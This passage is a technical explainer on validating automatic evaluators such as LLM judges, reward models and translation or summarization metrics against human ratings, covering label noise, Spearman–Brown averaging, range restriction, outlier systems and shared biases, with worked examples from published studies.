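Each human score is y = t + e, where t is the average rating the response would get from a very large group of raters and e is random error. The evaluator's score is x = u + d, where u is its average over many runs and d is the error in this run. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with t and u, they add nothing to the covariance of x and y, but they increase both variances, which are in the denominator of r.

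The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that is not random error. For the human scores, R_h = Var(t)/Var(y), and for the evaluator, R_x = Var(u)/Var(x). Two independent ratings of the same items would have an expected correlation equal to the reliability. Substituting Var(y) = Var(t)/R_h and Var(x) = Var(u)/R_x into Pearson's formula gives

r observed = r error-free × √(R_h × R_x).

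If the human labels have a reliability of 0.5 and the evaluator's scores have no random error, the factor is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so even an evaluator that reproduces t exactly has a correlation of only 0.71 with the labels. Two evaluators with error-free correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 would have observed correlations of 0.64 and 0.57, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07.

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for single ratings. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports reliabilities from 0.49 to 0.55 for individual ratings of LLM interpretations on three criteria. Labels for some tasks are much less noisy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the nine annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so label noise can explain very little of a judge's disagreement with the annotators.

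Dividing an observed r by √R_h estimates what r would be with perfect labels, which helps in judging how much an evaluator could improve. It does not help in deciding whether one evaluator is better than another, because the division enlarges the gap between their correlations and the chance variation in that gap by the same factor.

### More raters or more items

Averaging the ratings of k people leaves the variance of t as it was and divides the error variance by k. If a single rating has reliability R₁, the average of k ratings therefore has reliability

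R_k = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁].

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it fits real ratings well. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models' ratings with human ones, single ratings had reliabilities of 0.25 to 0.40 in three conditions. Averages over eight raters had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84, as the formula predicts, which put the ceiling on r at 0.85 to 0.92.

The table applies the formula to R₁ = 0.5 and the two evaluators with error-free correlations of 0.90 and 0.80. The last two columns assume that the team can afford 1,200 ratings in total. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves the gap from one sample to another. (The calculation uses the large-sample formula for dependent correlations and sets the correlation between the evaluators at 0.78.)

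| Raters per item | Reliability | Highest possible r | Observed gap | Items | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.071 | 1,200 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.082 | 600 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.087 | 400 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 240 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 120 | 2.9 |

On a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item raises the measured correlations and widens the gap between evaluators, but it leaves fewer items, which makes the gap less certain. For ranking evaluators, it is better to rate more items once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion about rankings from human evaluation, where studies with one rating on each of n documents gave consistently more stable results than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

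Whether to collect more items or more ratings per item depends on the measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings. More items helped most when the measure counted wins, but more ratings per item helped most for mean absolute error and for a measure of the distance between rating distributions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more ratings per item, combined with measures that use the distribution. It warns that p-values rise once the analysis accounts for differences between raters, so a test that ignores those differences can overstate significance.

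Rating every item only once also leaves no way to estimate R₁. A compromise is to have several people rate a random part of the sample and one person rate the rest.

### Why a judge can beat a human rater

A human rater's errors lower that rater's correlation with other people, just as an evaluator's errors lower its own. If all raters are equally good, the expected correlation between one rater and the average of k others is √(R₁ × R_k). With R₁ = 0.5 and a very large group of others, this is 0.71. A judge with no random error and an error-free correlation of 0.80 would have a higher correlation than the human, even though it differs systematically from the group and the human doesn't.

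The word "ceiling" can refer to a typical rater's agreement with the others or to the limit for an ideal model, which is the square root of the averaged ratings' reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both. An evaluator can exceed a typical rater's agreement, but it can exceed the limit for an ideal model only through sampling error or by sharing the raters' errors.

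Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, tested a program that scores the fluency of English learners. About 80 raters had scored each recording. A single rating had a reliability of 0.371 and the average rating 0.979. With these reliabilities, the highest possible correlation with the average is 0.99, but a single rater's expected correlation with it is only 0.60. The program's rank correlation with the average was 0.818, higher than that of 81% of the raters. The median rater reached 0.73, so the size of the program's lead over a human depends on which rater it is compared with.

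An LLM judge's lead over human raters can look larger than it is when the judge is compared with the average of many people but the people are compared with each other one at a time. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had 16 managers and an LLM judge score ten AI-written decisions on four criteria. The judge's Spearman correlation with the managers' average was 0.715, while pairs of managers correlated at only 0.158 on average. The average of 16 people contains much less noise than one person's ratings, so it is easier to correlate with. If pairs of managers correlate at 0.158, one manager should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. Using that figure reduces the judge's lead from about 0.56 to about 0.37, which is still large.

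In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well ten types of advertisement would fit at each of 31 places in chatbot answers, which gave 310 items. GPT-5 rated the same items, and its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the participants' average. For a fairer comparison, they also correlated each participant's ratings with the average of the other 35. GPT-5 had a higher correlation than 29 of the 36 participants.

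Leaving the participant out of the average is essential because the average would otherwise include that participant's own errors. If three people assign ratings entirely at random, each person's ratings have an expected correlation of √(1/3) = 0.58 with the average of all three, but zero with the average of the other two. With R₁ = 0.5, including the rater raises the expected correlation from 0.58 to 0.82. The inflation is smaller with 36 participants, but it always favours the humans because the judge's ratings are not part of the average.

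Xu and colleagues also measured rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose averaged ratings would do as well as the judge. They drew groups of participants at random, averaged each group's ratings and correlated them with the average of everyone else's. GPT-5 did about as well as the averaged ratings of two people. This is compatible with beating four out of five participants, because averaging even two people's ratings removes much of the noise. Averaging several LLM judges helped only a little, perhaps because different LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. The participants were highly educated people in China and the answers came from only seven prompts, so the figure of two raters may not apply to other tasks.

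### Items on which raters disagree

A judge can appear to match humans simply because the humans agree so little with each other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this by grouping items by how many raters chose the same label. In one dataset, MNLI, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge's label was Claude 3 Sonnet's most frequent answer over 20 runs. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works with any number of raters.

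| Items | Share of items | Humans with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five raters agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the judge seems as good as a human, but it looks much better than the humans on items where they disagree and worse on items where they are unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make the judge appear to approximate the human majority. They also simulated a labeller that chooses at random. When two humans disagree, a random third label matches one of them or neither, so it cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other.

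Part of the pattern follows from how the items were grouped. Human agreement is 1.00 on unanimous items by definition, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. The comparison also measures the judge's agreement with the majority, but the humans' agreement with other individuals. A more informative result is that the judge contradicted the majority on 11% of the unanimous items, and on 20% in a similar dataset called SNLI. Random label error is unlikely to explain most of those cases.

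Dropping the items on which raters disagree raises r, both by removing noise and by making the test easier. For the four groups of summaries in the previous section, the evaluator that reports only yes or no has an r of 0.60 with one person's answers and 0.71 with the majority of three. If the team keeps only unanimous items, r rises to 0.93. Only 59% of the items remain, and the share from the two clear-cut groups, where humans answer yes 95% or 5% of the time, rises from 50% to 73%.

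Filtering can also move two measures in opposite directions. On the coherence ratings in SummEval, where only 12% of summaries had unanimous ratings, Mistral Large's Spearman correlation with the median human rating rose from 0.56 on all items to 0.62 on the unanimous ones, while its alpha fell from 0.49 to 0.35. Raters agree more often on very high and very low scores, so filtering increased the share of those scores. Mistral put the summaries in a reasonable order but never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5.

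On disputed items, even the ranking of judges can depend on which human ratings they are compared with. For relevance, Elangovan and colleagues found that Mistral led Claude 3 Sonnet by 0.42 to 0.36 against the median of three raters, but Sonnet led by 0.22 to 0.19 against a single rater. Differences this small may be due to chance. Reporting results both for all items and separately by level of agreement is safer than discarding the disputed items, because many of them may be close calls that an evaluator has to make in practice.

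### Two checks against human raters

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an LLM can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For numerical ratings, it works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, calculate how far that rater's score is from the scores of the remaining raters, using the root mean square difference. Do the same for the LLM.
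2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as the rater, ρ_f, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the LLM, ρ_h. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a one-sided paired t-test of the null hypothesis ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
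4. Repeat this for every rater and correct the p-values for the number of tests, with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis. The LLM passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The allowance ε can change the result. Suppose the LLM is closer on 30 of 100 items, the rater is closer on 25, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so ρ_f = 0.75 and ρ_h = 0.70. With ε = 0.15, t is −2.69 and p is about 0.004, so the LLM wins against this rater before the correction. With ε = 0, t is −0.67 and p is about 0.25, so it does not win. Passing the test means the LLM is good enough given its lower cost, which is a weaker claim than being better than the raters.

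Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets, and their test did not always rank the models in the same order as Pearson's r. On SummEval, GPT-4o had the highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.54, and was at least as close as a randomly chosen rater on 48% of items. Mistral 7B had a correlation of only 0.12 but was at least as close on 62%, though neither model passed the test. They partly attribute this mismatch to most summaries getting similar scores, which lets an LLM stay close to the ratings without telling good summaries from bad. They also prove that the best possible judge under this test gives the average of all the ratings, so the test rewards predicting the group rather than imitating one person.

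The test is hard to pass when raters disagree strongly, and it needs the same people to rate many of the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human ratings for each and replaces one with the LLM's. The LLM passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a set limit, which is 10% by default. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Success depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one dataset is weak evidence that the judge would pass on another.

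Judge's Verdict, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, begins with Pearson's r. Of its 54 judges, 36 reached at least 0.80 with the average of three annotators. The next step calculates each judge's Cohen's kappa with the individual annotators and compares it with the kappas between the annotators, which averaged 0.801:

z = (κ_judge − mean human κ) / standard deviation of human κ.

Of the 27 judges that passed, Han and colleagues call 23 human-like because their z was between −1 and 1, and four "super-consistent" because their z was above 1. The nine that failed had a high r but agreed too little with the annotators on the actual scores.

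The step helps catch judges that are too harsh or too generous, but its cut-off is fragile. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. With a limit of 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1, 18 judges would pass, and with 1.96, 33 would. The labels can also be odd. One judge with κ = 0.804 counts as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, counts as human-like. A good judge with little random error can be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other, so this doesn't show that it has reached the highest possible correlation. If the annotators' weighted kappa of 0.79 approximates the reliability of one rating, the highest possible r with their average is about 0.96, and the best judge had 0.88.

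### Noise in the evaluator's own scores

*Rating Roulette* (2025) ran LLM judges three times on the same items. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, agreement between a judge's own runs (alpha) was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Unlike label noise, random error in evaluator scores can differ between evaluators and change their ranking. Suppose the human labels have a reliability of 0.5, and judge 1 has an error-free correlation of 0.90 but a reliability of only 0.7. Its observed r is 0.90 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53. Judge 2 has an error-free correlation of 0.80 and no random error, so its observed r is 0.57 and it ranks first. This ranking is right for a developer who will run the judge once per response, but judge 1 would be the better choice if scores were averaged over several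 runs.

The Spearman–Brown formula applies to runs as well as raters. If we treat Qwen 3's alpha of 0.563 as its reliability, averaging three runs would raise that reliability to about 0.79 and increase the correlation with human scores by roughly 19%. A fair comparison uses the same number of runs for each judge, or the number the developer intends to use.

Running a judge more times does not correct errors that it repeats every time. On MNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet's runs agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.96, but its majority answer agreed with the human majority at only 0.72.

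A reward model should give the same response the same score every time, but in practice it may not. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that a user found an older reward model's accuracy depended on the batch size, the number of inputs the computer processes together. Accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3. The causes included errors in cutting off long texts, wrongly formatted conversations and small numerical differences. After some fixes, a stronger model's accuracy still changed from 76.4% with a batch size of 1 to 77.6% with 20, a net change of 11 pairs out of 985. The article describes an error of 1 to 3% as unavoidable on most results of this kind.

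Pearson's r may be less affected. The stronger model's average margin changed by only 0.5%, which suggests that most scores moved slightly and that the verdict flipped mainly on pairs with margins near zero. Still, anyone comparing two reward models that are a percentage point apart should use the same batch size and other settings for both, then repeat the comparison with different settings.

### Biases that raters and evaluators share

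The attenuation formula assumes that the humans' errors and the evaluator's errors are uncorrelated. If both overrate long answers, for example, their errors are positively correlated, which raises r.

Suppose response quality has a variance of 1. Human scores equal quality plus a bias towards length with variance 0.5, unrelated to quality, and random error with variance 0.5. Evaluator A's scores equal quality plus random error with variance 0.5. Evaluator B has the same amount of random error and shares the humans' length bias.

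| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with quality | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| r with one human rater | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| r with the average of very many raters | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Evaluator B is worse at measuring quality but has the higher r. Adding raters widens its lead from 0.17 to 0.20, because averaging removes the raters' random errors but leaves their shared bias. Reliability doesn't reveal the problem, because shared bias counts as signal when reliability is calculated.

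An LLM judge could plausibly share human raters' biases, because developers train many LLMs on human preferences. Ozturk Birim and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that raters favour answers that confirm their beliefs and that models learn to supply such answers. A judge with the same tendency would agree with those raters for the wrong reason. To detect this, a team needs a different kind of test, such as questions with verifiable answers or pairs of responses that differ in length but not in content, because more ratings of the same kind would not reveal it.

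## Correlation among responses or systems of similar quality

People mostly use evaluators for close comparisons. A developer compares a new model with its previous version, and a reward model in training scores several responses from the same policy. Researchers usually test evaluators on items that differ much more in quality, which raises r. Keeping only items of similar quality lowers r even when the evaluator's errors stay the same size, an effect known as range restriction. A low correlation on such a subset therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator is worse at close comparisons. How a team picks the subset can also affect which evaluator ranks first.

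### The range restriction formula

Suppose that an evaluator's score is x = a + by + e, where y is the human score and e is an error that is unrelated to y and equally variable at every level of y. The correlation then depends on how much of the variance in x comes from y and how much from e:

r² / (1 − r²) = b²Var(y) / Var(e).

Picking items by their human scores changes Var(y) but leaves b and Var(e) as they were. Let u be the standard deviation of the human scores in the subset divided by their standard deviation in the full set. The right-hand side shrinks to u² times its old value, and solving for the new correlation r′ gives

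r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If a team keeps only the middle third of items whose human scores follow a normal distribution, u is about 0.25. An evaluator with r = 0.9 on the full set then has r′ = 0.225/√(0.19 + 0.051) = 0.46 on the remaining items, about half its original correlation.

An evaluator whose correlation starts at 0.80 falls to 0.32. The two evaluators keep their order because u describes the human scores, so it is the same for both. The gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.14, but it is harder to tell from chance. The standard error of a single correlation is about (1 − r²)/√n, which is four times as large at 0.46 as at 0.90 for the same n, and the subset has fewer items, which increases it further.

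The formula also works for pairs, with score differences in place of scores. Even if a set of pairs covers the whole range of quality, the range of differences is restricted when the two responses in each pair are close in quality.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, errors of equal size along the whole line, and selection on only one of the two correlated variables, no matter which. *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) calls such selection direct restriction, and selection through a third variable indirect restriction. Its standard example is a university that can check its admission test only on the applicants it admitted.

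Real data follow the formula approximately. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses scores from 668 people who took both main US college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. The two scores correlated at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, u was 0.51 and the correlation was 0.43, while the formula gives 0.41.

The formula is most useful as a baseline. If an evaluator's r on a similar-quality subset is near the predicted value, there is no sign that the evaluator is especially weak on those items. If r is far below it, the evaluator probably has trouble with them, for example because it gives nearly every good answer the top mark. The same formula with 1/u in place of u converts a restricted correlation back into a full-range one, turning 0.46 back into 0.90 in the example. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* describes a function that does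 this.

Keeping only the best and worst items has the opposite effect. It makes u greater than 1 and raises r.

### Outlier systems

One very bad system can widen the range of human scores enough to raise every evaluator's correlation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured this effect on the translation systems and metrics of the 2019 WMT contest. They identified outliers from the human scores s in three steps:

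1. Calculate the median absolute deviation, MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|). The factor 1.483 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution.
2. Calculate z = (s − median(s)) / MAD for each system.
3. Remove every system whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

They used medians because an outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation that would be used to detect it. Suppose seven systems have human scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −1.5. The median is 0 and the MAD is 0.30, so the last system has z = −5.1 and is removed. With the mean and standard deviation, its z would be only −2.2 and it would be kept. No z-score calculated that way from seven values can exceed 2.27.

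The rule deliberately ignores the metric scores. A system with an average human score and a very low metric score is an outlier on a scatter plot, but it is also evidence of an error by the metric.

In English–German translation, the rule removed two of 22 systems. The last column of the table gives the value of u that, under the range restriction formula, would produce each metric's fall.

| Metric | r, 22 systems | r, 20 systems | Implied u |
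|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0 |

TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, ESIM is a trained neural network, and YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference. BLEU's correlation was 0.02 lower than ESIM's with all 22 systems and 0.12 lower without the outliers.

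All the metrics are compared with the same human scores, so the true u must be the same for all of them. The values of u for the first five metrics are close together, given that rounding has a large effect on correlations near 1. Their correlations therefore fell about as much as expected if the metrics were unchanged and only the range had narrowed. With u = 0.36, the r for YiSi-2 should have fallen to about 0.64, but it fell to zero. YiSi-2 had separated the worst systems from the other 20, but its scores were no help in ordering those 20.

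Outliers can also change which metric correlates better with human judgments. For Kazakh–English, chrF had a higher correlation than BLEU over 11 systems (0.98 vs. 0.95), but a lower one after two outliers were removed (0.77 vs. 0.91).

Removing outliers can make a metric look better, so it isn't always the stricter test. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. In English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a poor system a very high score, and its r was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. Removing the system hides this serious mistake, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. Reporting both figures, with a scatter plot, shows whether the result depends on one or two systems.

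### Unstable correlations over a few strong systems

When the organisers of the 2019 contest kept only the best N systems and lowered N step by step to four, the metrics' correlations with human judgements fell towards zero or below in seven of 18 language pairs, which made it look as if metrics stopped working once systems became good.

Mathur and colleagues doubted that high system quality explained the fall in correlation. If it did, the fall should have been steepest in the four language pairs whose best systems were close to human translators. The correlation did fall in German–English and English–German, but it stayed level in English–Russian and rose in English–Chinese. It also fell in English–Kazakh, even though the best systems there were far from human quality.

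Lowering N also leaves systems that are better on average but fewer in number. To separate these two effects, they sorted the systems by human score and computed r over a rolling window, starting with the worst four and moving up one system at a time to the best four. They did the same with windows of eight.

Correlations over four consecutively ranked systems varied widely. In German–English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with the human scores over the systems ranked second to fifth, but replacing the fifth system with the first changed their correlation to −1. Correlations over eight systems were steadier but showed no consistent trend with quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics fail on strong systems.

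Statistical theory explains the jumps. If two sets of normally distributed scores are independent, r over four items is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so on average one such window in ten will have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 by chance.

Summarization research has mixed results on this question. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected human judgments of 25 recent systems, 11 that copy sentences from the article and 14 that write new ones. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. On older data, its correlation with human scores shrank as they kept fewer of the top systems. On the new data, it stayed high within each type of system, but every metric's correlation shrank when they mixed the two types. Correlation therefore often falls among the best systems, but not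 always, and with groups this small, some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Close pairs according to the evaluator

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked at pairs of systems with nearly the same metric score, rather than at the best systems. In the recent papers they surveyed, the average improvement over earlier systems on a standard news dataset was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. The systems used to validate ROUGE were much more spread out. In one of the two datasets, they formed clusters about five points apart.

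They used Kendall's τ rather than Pearson's r because researchers mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better. For each metric, they calculated τ only on pairs of systems whose scores on that metric differed by less than some limit.

On SummEval, BERTScore had a τ of 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest 20%. ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.45 over all pairs, but only 0.08 over pairs less than 0.5 points apart. On the other dataset, REALSumm, ROUGE-1 had 0.73 and 0.0 respectively. ROUGE-1 was thus hardly better than chance at judging improvements of the size that papers typically reported.

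Each of these estimates is based on only 24 pairs, the closest 20% of the 120 pairs formed by SummEval's 16 systems. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly, while BERTScore's 0.42 means about 17 and 7. The two metrics are also evaluated on different sets of pairs, because each metric's own scores determine which pairs are close.

That design is suitable for deciding whether to believe a ROUGE difference of 0.3, but less so for ranking metrics.

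### Three ways to select similar items

Selecting by an evaluator's own scores is a problem because its mistakes tend to occur where its scores are close. In the following example, humans have compared the two responses in each of six pairs. The table gives the margins of two evaluators, which are negative where the evaluator disagrees with the humans.

| Pair | Margin of evaluator A | Margin of evaluator B |
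|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | −1 | 6 |

Both evaluators are right on five of six pairs, but each does worse than the other when its own scores are used to select the closest pairs. On the three pairs that evaluator A scores most closely (4, 5 and 6), A is right on two and B on all three. On the three that B scores most closely (1, 2 and 4), A is right on all three and B on two.

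Psychologists know the same effect from personnel selection. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, calculated how it affects two aptitude tests when the military admits recruits by their scores on the better one. Among all applicants, the tests correlate with job performance at 0.50 and 0.45, and with each other at 0.50. If only the top 70% are admitted, the better test still has the higher correlation with performance among those recruits, at 0.38 against 0.37. Its correlation is the lower one if only the top 60% are admitted (0.35 against 0.36) or the top 5% (0.21 against 0.30), so a researcher who had data only on those recruits would pick the wrong test.

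For any selection variable z, the correlation between x and y in the subset is

r′ = [r_xy − r_xz·r_yz(1 − u²)] / √{[1 − r_xz²(1 − u²)] · [1 − r_yz²(1 − u²)]},

where u now refers to the standard deviation of z. The assumptions are the same as before. If z is the human score or the evaluator's own score, this reduces to the simpler formula.

The next table applies it to two evaluators with r1h = 0.90, r2h = 0.80 and r12 = 0.78. In each row, the team narrows the selection variable to u = 0.25. The third measure is another score, such as an older metric, that correlates at 0.80 with the human scores and at 0.75 with each evaluator.

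| Items selected for similar scores from | Remaining spread of human scores | r1h | r2h | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The humans | 25% | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Evaluator 1 | 49% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Evaluator 2 | 63% | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| A third measure | 63% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The two evaluators are the same in every row, but the gap between their correlations with human preferences ranges from 0.02 to 0.44. If they correlated with each other at 0.72 instead of 0.78, selecting by evaluator 1's scores would even put evaluator 1 behind, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.55 for evaluator 2.

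Selecting responses by a third measure is fairer than selecting them by either evaluator's own scores, but it is neutral only if the measure correlates equally with both. If it correlated at 0.90 with evaluator 1 and 0.70 with evaluator 2, the gap would shrink from 0.23 to 0.13. A team that selects responses with similar ROUGE scores therefore puts evaluators that resemble ROUGE at a disadvantage. Even mild selection can halve a correlation. In a simulation in the chapter *Indirect Selection*, a third measure correlates at 0.80 with both variables, and dropping roughly the lowest 30% of cases on it lowers the correlation between the two variables from 0.50 to 0.25.

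For ranking evaluators, selection by human scores is usually the best choice, since it treats both alike.

### When humans cannot separate close items

When items are selected for their similar human scores, a low correlation may reflect unreliable human labels rather than a poor evaluator, because people also struggle to tell close items apart.

Suppose that single human ratings have a reliability of 0.5. Even an evaluator that measures quality perfectly can then reach only r = 0.71, because of attenuation. If the team uses those same ratings to select items, and the selected items' ratings have a quarter of the original standard deviation (u = 0.25), the perfect evaluator's r drops to 0.24.

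The drop is so large because selecting on a noisy score makes the noise negatively correlated with true quality. If two responses received the same rating but one is really better, the better one's rating must have the more negative error. Hunter and colleagues give an example in which selection produces a correlation of −0.47 between true scores and errors. In the case above, the selected items have almost equal ratings, but the spread of their true quality is still 73% of what it was in the full set.

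A second set of ratings raises the perfect evaluator's correlation from 0.24 to 0.59 if the team selects items by one person's ratings and correlates the evaluator's scores with another person's.

Deutsch and colleagues caution that the human labels behind their own results may be too noisy. Humans had judged only 100 summaries per system, and system rankings based on two random samples of that size agreed at a τ of only about 0.80 to 0.85. If the labels are good enough, the low correlations between metrics and human judgments mean that the metrics cannot detect small improvements; otherwise, the metrics' reliability for such improvements is unknown.

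Because evidence about systems of similar quality is scarce, they recommend that annotators compare the outputs of such systems directly instead of rating many systems of very different quality. They also recommend that developers of new metrics report the correlation for several sizes of score difference, alongside the overall correlation.

Part of the noise is easy to remove because metrics can score summaries that have no human judgments. Deutsch and colleagues averaged metric scores over all 11,490 articles in the test set rather than the 100 with human judgments. This cut the variance of the systems' metric scores by about 99% and made the confidence intervals for the correlations 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm, though the noise in the human scores remained.

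### Easy and hard pairs for reward models and LLM judges

Benchmarks for reward models now take the size of the difference in human ratings into account when choosing pairs. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset in which human translators had rated five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. Its easy subset pairs the highest-rated translation with the lowest-rated one, and its hard subset pairs two of the other three that have similar ratings. The ratings had to differ by at least 0.25 points in easy pairs and 0.50 in hard pairs, to exclude pairs whose order might be noise.

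Each subset has 100 pairs for each of four translation directions (English to and from German, and English to and from Chinese). The table gives average accuracy over the four directions for some of the best evaluators.

| Evaluator | Type | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 92.8% | 72.3% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | LLM judge | 91.6% | 71.5% |
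| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 91.3% | 68.3% |
| Eurus RM 7B | Reward model | 91.0% | 69.0% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Reward model | 86.5% | 65.0% |

These models are old, so their accuracies are a poor guide to current evaluators, but the pattern is still informative. Every evaluator lost between 20 and 23 percentage points on the harder pairs, and the order changed only among evaluators with similar accuracies. The harder pairs did not reveal a particular weakness in any one evaluator.

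Differences look larger in single translation directions. On easy English-to-German pairs, the three judges tied at 95%. On the hard ones, Aya Expanse reached 69%, GPT-4 Turbo 66% and GPT-4o 61%. With 100 pairs, however, the standard error of each figure is almost five points. The older metric CometKiwi, which Gehrmann ran on the hard pairs, reached 68% in this direction but only 59% from German to English, where GPT-4o reached 71%.

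Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, use no human labels. They damage an output, for example by deleting or swapping words, and check whether a metric scores the original higher than the damaged version. The metric's local accuracy is the share of these pairs it ranks correctly within one group of outputs, such as those of one system.

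The tests covered metrics for translation, speech recognition and ranked lists of recommendations. Local accuracy varied significantly between groups in all three tasks. The order of the metrics also changed between groups in translation and ranking, but hardly at all in speech recognition, where there is usually one correct transcript and the metrics are similar to each other.

In translation, local accuracy rose with the quality of the output, which seems to contradict the concern that metrics fail on strong systems. Deviyani and Diaz offer the simpler explanation that an error harms a good translation much more than a bad one, so the pairs built from good translations were further apart in quality and easier to rank. They also concede that a strong system would seldom drop a word, so their test doesn't show whether a metric can choose between two good translations.

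Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had LLMs damage reference texts to six specified degrees and ranked metrics by their correlation with the degree of damage. This ranking correlated with the one based on human judgments at up to 0.96 for question answering, but only at 0.28 to 0.49 for English–Czech translation. They attribute the low figures to the English–Czech systems being uniformly strong and therefore hard to rank, and expect ranking to be easier for languages with less training data, where systems vary more. Their results support this only weakly, because the range for English–Icelandic, a pair with less training data, was almost the same, at 0.27 to 0.51.

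The two rankings agreed much more closely for Czech–Ukrainian, at 0.79 to 0.95, but partly because of a software fault. The standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so it failed on Ukrainian text and ranked as clearly bad both times. A few obvious failures like this raised the agreement between the rankings, just as two bad systems had made YiSi-2 look reliable.

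## Correlation on items where the evaluators disagree

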